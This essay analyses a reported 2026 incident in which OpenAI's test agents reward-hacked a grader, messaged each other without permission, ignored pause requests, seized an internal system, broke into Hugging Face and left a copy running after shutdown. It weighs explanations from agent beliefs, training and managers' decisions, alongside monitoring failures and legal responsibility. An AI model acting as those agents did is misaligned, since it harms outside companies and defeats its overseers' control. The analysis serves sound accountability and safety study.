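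Machines with the same weights and a common message board may still not share any intention, which is the usual reply to talk of a hive mind. Copies of a model often do the same thing without coordinating. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a similar case from John Searle, in which people scattered around a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers could make exactly the same movements as part of a performance, but unlike the people escaping the rain, they would be acting together.

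Anthropic's three copies had the same weights but fought each other. DeepMind's agents had the same weights and channels of communication, which some used to pass on the trick and others used to denounce it. Machines with the same weights have the same dispositions, but these can lead to opposite actions when the machines' instructions or experiences differ. Machines that share a message may also use it for different purposes.

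This is a good reply to anyone who infers a single mind from shared weights or messages, but it doesn't show that a group agent is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an American graduate student during the space race whose research grant exists because the United States wants to beat the Soviet Union. The student cares only about a career and a mortgage. If the United States is a group agent, the student helps it pursue a goal the student doesn't share, just as bees presumably help their hive survive without intending to.

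Natural selection has favoured bee colonies whose members work well together, so we have reason to expect a colony to behave as if it had one goal. We have less reason to expect this of the machines in these experiments. Training could provide a similar reason if it rewarded groups of machines for their joint results, as OpenAI's training of models alongside other agents may do, but connecting a hundred copies of a model does not provide one by itself.

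If a bee colony loses many of its foragers, other bees take over their job. We could test a group of machines for this by stopping all the agents that do one part of the work and seeing whether the rest take it over. If they did, that would be strong evidence that the group's behaviour serves a goal, but the goal might still belong to the members, if each had it in its instructions and could see from the message board what was missing. A group goal would explain most in a case like the update with three conditions, where the group reliably acts on a view that none of its members holds.

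## When explanations compete, and where human choices come in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing cooperated without being asked to and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. People have explained this by the agents' beliefs and goals, their training, the group they formed, and the decisions of OpenAI's managers. Some write as if accepting one explanation meant rejecting the others. Occasionally it does, but more often people who give different explanations are answering different questions.

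### Three civilizations

The best-known account is an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that retells two long reports as the story of three secret AI "civilizations", each built on the remains of the last. He compares one coordinating agent to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great.

Without the ancient history, this is an explanation from the intentional stance. Many agents had test tasks that they couldn't solve in the intended way. They soon got the right answers by cheating, and OpenAI's grading program would have accepted those answers. But the agents had read a description of the test that led them to expect a grader that would also check how they had found the answers, so they kept looking for ways to satisfy it. The contrastive question is why they carried on for days rather than handing in the answers they had. Their false belief about the grader explains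 this well, and it is hard to see what else would, since carrying on did nothing for their scores.

Researchers could check this by repeating the test and truthfully telling half of the agents that only the answer counted. If those agents carried on as long as the others, the false belief wasn't what kept the others going. Without this comparison, the evidence is mostly what the agents wrote, and written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced an action.

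The word "civilization" concerns a different question, why agents with separate tasks helped one another rather than working alone. Patel's most striking evidence is that some agents ended their own attempts early so that the others could learn how the grader behaved. Sceptics replied that these agents already expected to fail and had nothing to lose. Patel quotes one that was reluctant to give up its remaining budget but did so because the information would be valuable to many others. A single quotation can't settle this, and one would have to compare agents that still expected to pass with agents that didn't. If only agents that expected to fail volunteered, "sacrifice" would be the wrong word.

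The group was also less united than the word "civilization" suggests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, and some refused to take part, writing that the attack was unethical. But Patel reports that over 90% of the 533 agents active at one stage joined in.

### Lines of code

Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints the neuroscientist Anil Seth's reply to the essay. Some of the phrases Seth attacks describe experience. In the essay, agents become giddy with excitement, many of them die, and a long run of failures probably feels like a week of banging their heads against a wall. Seth answers that agents experience nothing. Nobody has shown that these agents did, and the explanation works just as well without the phrases, because an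 agent that expects a strict grader will do the same things whether or not it feels anything.

Seth also denies that agents assume, think or want anything, and compares them to water running down a slope. This is harder to accept. Nobody programmed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the comparison with water fails as Searle's did, because we can predict water's path from the slope but have nothing similar from which to predict what the agents will do. Even OpenAI, whose account is much drier than Patel's, writes that the agents "believed" their answers were insufficient.

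Olson points out in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that a scientist could describe a viral infection in the same dramatic style. The comparison is a good argument against phrases like "brave comrades", but a weaker one against attributing beliefs to the agents. They apparently carried on because of something they had read, whereas what people publish about a cell has no effect on how a virus enters it.

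In an addendum, Patel defends the language of intention by saying that the behaviour is "impossible to make sense of" without it. Olson quotes a milder version, that making sense of it would only be "difficult". Only the stronger version would provide the kind of evidence that List takes as showing real agency. The incident supports just the milder one, because the investigators worked from what the agents did and wrote, not from what was going on inside the model.

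A more radical remedy is to describe only what the programs did and never what they wanted, as Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* recommends. That rule is sensible for establishing the facts, but a list of acts doesn't explain why the agents carried on. The same article also compares a task to a contract. Researchers tell an agent to solve for X, but they can't forbid every method in advance, and the best way to get X may be one they never thought of. This explanation is reasonable, but it assumes that the agent wants X.

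Seth argues that the language matters because it distracts people from OpenAI's lax testing, may lead them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. Only the misunderstanding would be a fault in the explanation itself. The other two effects are reasons to write about the incident carefully, even if Patel is right about the grader.

The critics have their own explanation, but it answers a different question, which is why the attack went ahead rather than failing at the start. Roberts, in *Why AI Isn't Conscious*, quotes Marcus's verdict that the real scandal is OpenAI's inept security, together with its marketing. Olson concludes that "the failures were human". Evidence that the same agents would have escaped a well-guarded test just as easily would count against these explanations, but evidence about what the agents believed would not.

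### Labels, tasks and training

OpenAI names four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking (earning a reward by unintended means), persistence at tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. On their own, these labels restate the behaviour without explaining it. "They cheated because they were prone to reward hacking" might be true of any cheat. The company's data about tasks and training make the explanation more than a label.

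OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another during the attack, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. This helps explain why agents with unsolved tasks, rather than those whose tasks had known solutions, looked for a way round the test. It is weaker evidence that they were reacting to the impossibility itself, because an agent that can't solve its task also runs for longer and has more time to come across other agents. Researchers could separate the two explanations by including tasks that are solvable but very slow.

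OpenAI also looked back through a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common as the run went on. OpenAI believes the messages began as a side effect of training models to work in teams. Training also reinforced some of the cheating. This is a selection explanation of why the model looked for a way to cheat rather than reporting that it was stuck.

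A rising rate isn't proof, since a model becomes more capable in many ways during training and may simply notice more ways to cheat. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a better test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to be able to search the training data for similar incidents, then remove parts of the data and see how the model's behaviour changes. If a model that had never earned a reward by cheating attacked just as often, OpenAI's explanation would be hard to defend.

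### The people who could have stopped it

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, think that all this attention to the agents helps the company. Their question is why the tests were still running in the second week of July when staff could have stopped them. The answer is a list of dates:

- **26 May:** An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. It did not shut anything down.
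- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** Another alert revealed that agents had gained control of one of OpenAI's own systems. The company made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- **10–13 July:** About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. It shut down the research models on 23 July, and found a last copy still running on 29 July.

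This explanation would fail if the staff couldn't have understood what they were seeing, or if stopping the tests would have made no difference. OpenAI partly relies on the first point, saying that the people who dealt with the alert of 5 July did not know about the agents' messages, although colleagues had seen some in May. The list also needs correcting, because Nguyen and colleagues mention 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in their entry for 27 June, but by Patel's account those figures belong to the period after 8 July. The staff who looked into the June alert may therefore have seen something much less alarming.

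Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They did not assess how well the safeguards worked. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did but not of what the managers decided, so anyone who judges by the amount of published detail will tend to look for the causes in the agents.

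Nguyen and colleagues go too far, however, when they write that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". The same decisions applied to the agents that attacked and the agents that refused, so no manager's decision explains why they acted differently.

### Four questions about behaviour

Biologists once had a similar dispute over whether instinct, learning or usefulness to the species explained animal behaviour. In 1963 Nikolaas Tinbergen pointed out that "Why does this animal do that?" can mean four different questions, about mechanism, development, function or evolution. In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed asking the same four questions about machines. Rahwan recruited 22 colleagues for the paper, from fields including robotics and anthropology, according to Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist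 of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

| Question | Why a songbird sings | Why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: what produces the behaviour now? | Longer days change its hormones | They expected a strict grader and read one another's messages |
| Development: how did this individual come to behave like this? | It learned its song from adult birds | Training reinforced some cheating and taught teamwork |
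| Function: what does the behaviour achieve that keeps it in use? | Song attracts mates and warns off rivals | Persistence and teamwork solve hard problems |
| Evolution: how did the trait arise and spread over generations? | Its ancestors sang | Developers carry successful methods over from one model to the next |

The hormones do not make the mates irrelevant. Likewise, Patel's account of the grader is mostly about mechanism and OpenAI's training data are about development, so both can be correct. The answer about function also explains why the agents would carry out an attack that was useless even to them, since OpenAI wanted the persistence behind it. Patel says the company was training the model to keep trying at problems that seem impossible, such as mathematical conjectures that have been unresolved for decades.

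The bottom row is the most speculative, and it is where machines differ most from animals. A useful mutation takes many generations to spread through a population of birds, whereas a company can copy a change overnight to every machine it runs. Which changes spread also depends on what companies can sell. Olson's complaint that people call these firms "labs", as if they had no profit motive, belongs in this row and is compatible with the explanations in the rows above.

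Real conflicts arise when people give incompatible answers to the same question about the same runs. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writes that the agents were coordinating as instructed. OpenAI says that they were supposed to work independently. These can't both be true, and anyone with the agents' instructions could find out which is. OpenAI does let agents talk to one another in some of its other tests and training, which may have caused the confusion. Explanations of the mechanism can also conflict. Patel's would conflict with the view that the agents would have carried on whatever they believed about the grader, and telling the agents the truth about the grader would show which is right.

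Tinbergen studied wild animals, so his scheme has no separate row for the decisions of OpenAI's managers. But those decisions are already part of every row, because somebody chose what the grader would check, what training would reward, which abilities were worth having, and which earlier methods to reuse. One could also extend the questions from the machine to the people and machines together, as OpenEvo's *Machine Behavior & Agency* does in applying Tinbergen's scheme to education about AI.

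### An act nobody intended

Suppose a zookeeper leaves a gate open and a tiger mauls a visitor. The tiger's hunger explains why it attacked the visitor rather than walking past, and the open gate explains why it was among the visitors rather than in its enclosure. The hunger doesn't make the gate any less of a cause, and a person's choice can explain the mauling even though nobody intended it.

OpenAI left off most of the safeguards that protect its customers, because it wanted to see what the models could do without them. After the incident, it measured how often a model would compromise its surroundings during the same kind of test. Adding the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT could cut the rate by more than a factor of 100. The model was the same, so the difference came from a setting that people had chosen. Nguyen and colleagues criticise OpenAI, but its measurement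 is the best evidence for their view.

OpenAI also says that its current monitor for the agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is slightly weaker evidence about what would have happened in July, because the company improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. Still, it was already running similar monitors on many training runs and had not switched them on for these tests.

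These choices are structuring causes. They created a system in which a difficult task could lead to a break-in, though each carried out an innocent general intention, such as measuring a model's full abilities. They explain why there was a break-in at all, but not why the agents attacked Hugging Face rather than some other company. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected to find information about the test there.

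### Asking the programmer

Courts have already dealt with programs that did something no person decided on. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered 13 trades from one day in April 2017, in which a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold the cryptocurrency Ether at about 10 Bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. The buyers hadn't chosen to pay this. Quoine, which ran the exchange, had changed some passwords and forgotten to update its own trading program, so the program could no longer fetch prices from elsewhere. Orders on the exchange ran out, and Quoine's software automatically closed two customers' positions, buying Ether from the only sellers left.

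Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, deliberately chose the price of 10 Bitcoin, but he did not choose the trades. He had written the price into the program as a fallback, so that it would still have a number to use if the market was empty.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued, among other defences, that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. B2C2 would have had to know this before the contracts were formed, but, as the Singapore Law Review points out, they were formed without any human thinking about them. Most of the judges therefore asked what Boonen had in mind. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test was whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept the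 offer, and had acted to take advantage of that. The relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the contract was formed. The defence failed, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

The judges looked to the programmer because B2C2's program was deterministic, which they defined as always producing the same output from the same input. They added that such a program does only what its programmer made it do and can't develop its own responses. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* gives the same reason, that the program had to stay within limits its programmer had set.

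A learned policy can be deterministic even if its developers can't explain what it does. If we switch off the random draw in a language model, it will in principle always give the same output for the same input, so it meets the court's definition of deterministic. Yet its developers could tell a judge almost nothing about why it produced a particular sentence. Boonen was worth asking because Boonen had written the rule and understood it, which had little to do with the software being deterministic. Kingsley Napley, a law firm, observed after the trial that the case might have been much harder if the software had set its own price limits. The trial court left cases of that kind to later judges.

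For a learned policy, a court could ask what its developers and operators knew about its tendencies. Suppose B2C2 had instead used a trained program, even though it had quoted absurd prices in tests whenever the market was empty. Nobody would have written "10 Bitcoin" anywhere, but the firm would have known roughly what Boonen knew. The evidence would come from test results, alerts and training records rather than a programmer's memory. The Court of Appeal's choice of period suits this approach, because people find out most of what they know about a learned policy after training it.

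One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. That test works unchanged for a learned policy, since nobody needs to understand the program. But it suits a contract better than a break-in, because a court can't undo a break-in as it can a contract.

### The responsibility gap

Years before language models, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that no such test could work in general. In a 2004 paper called "The responsibility gap", Matthias reasoned roughly as follows:

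1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict what it will do.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns can't, in principle, predict everything it will do.
3. So they aren't responsible for what it does when they couldn't have predicted it.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

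Matthias thought that society would have to choose between giving up such machines and living with the gap.

The usual reply is that the first step requires too much. Negligence depends on whether somebody failed to take reasonable care against a kind of harm that they should have foreseen, and they need not have foreseen the details. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could reasonably have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because the employer could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child.

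By the same reasoning, it is enough that OpenAI could have foreseen harm to some outside company, even if it didn't predict an attack on Hugging Face. When it resumed the tests on 7 July, its agents had already reached the internet without permission and taken control of one of its own systems, and the test consisted of tasks in breaking into software. Those facts made such harm foreseeable. OpenAI's best answer is that no one person knew all of them, since one team saw the first signs in May and another responded in July. A court would then have to decide whether a company knows what its employees know separately. It could also ask whether a careful company would have made sure the warning reached the people who needed it. OpenAI now says that some of the early signs should have triggered an earlier response.

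Negligence can't always substitute for intent. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins notes that hacking is a crime only if somebody does it knowingly. If neither OpenAI nor its staff knew that the agents were attacking Hugging Face, nobody may have committed a crime, even if the company has to pay for the damage. Hutchins himself criticises OpenAI as reckless because its barriers were weak and it monitored the agents too little to stop them in time.

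A company could also test its agents thoroughly, watch them closely, and still cause a kind of harm that nobody had seen before. It wouldn't be negligent. A legislature could still make it pay, as many legal systems do with people who keep dangerous animals, but that wouldn't mean the company was to blame, and Matthias was mainly asking about blame. The gap may be wider for individuals such as the MJ Rathbun agent's operator, who had no test results or security team to consult. For large developers, it shrinks each time someone investigates an incident and publishes the findings, because the next company can no longer say it had no reason to expect a similar one.
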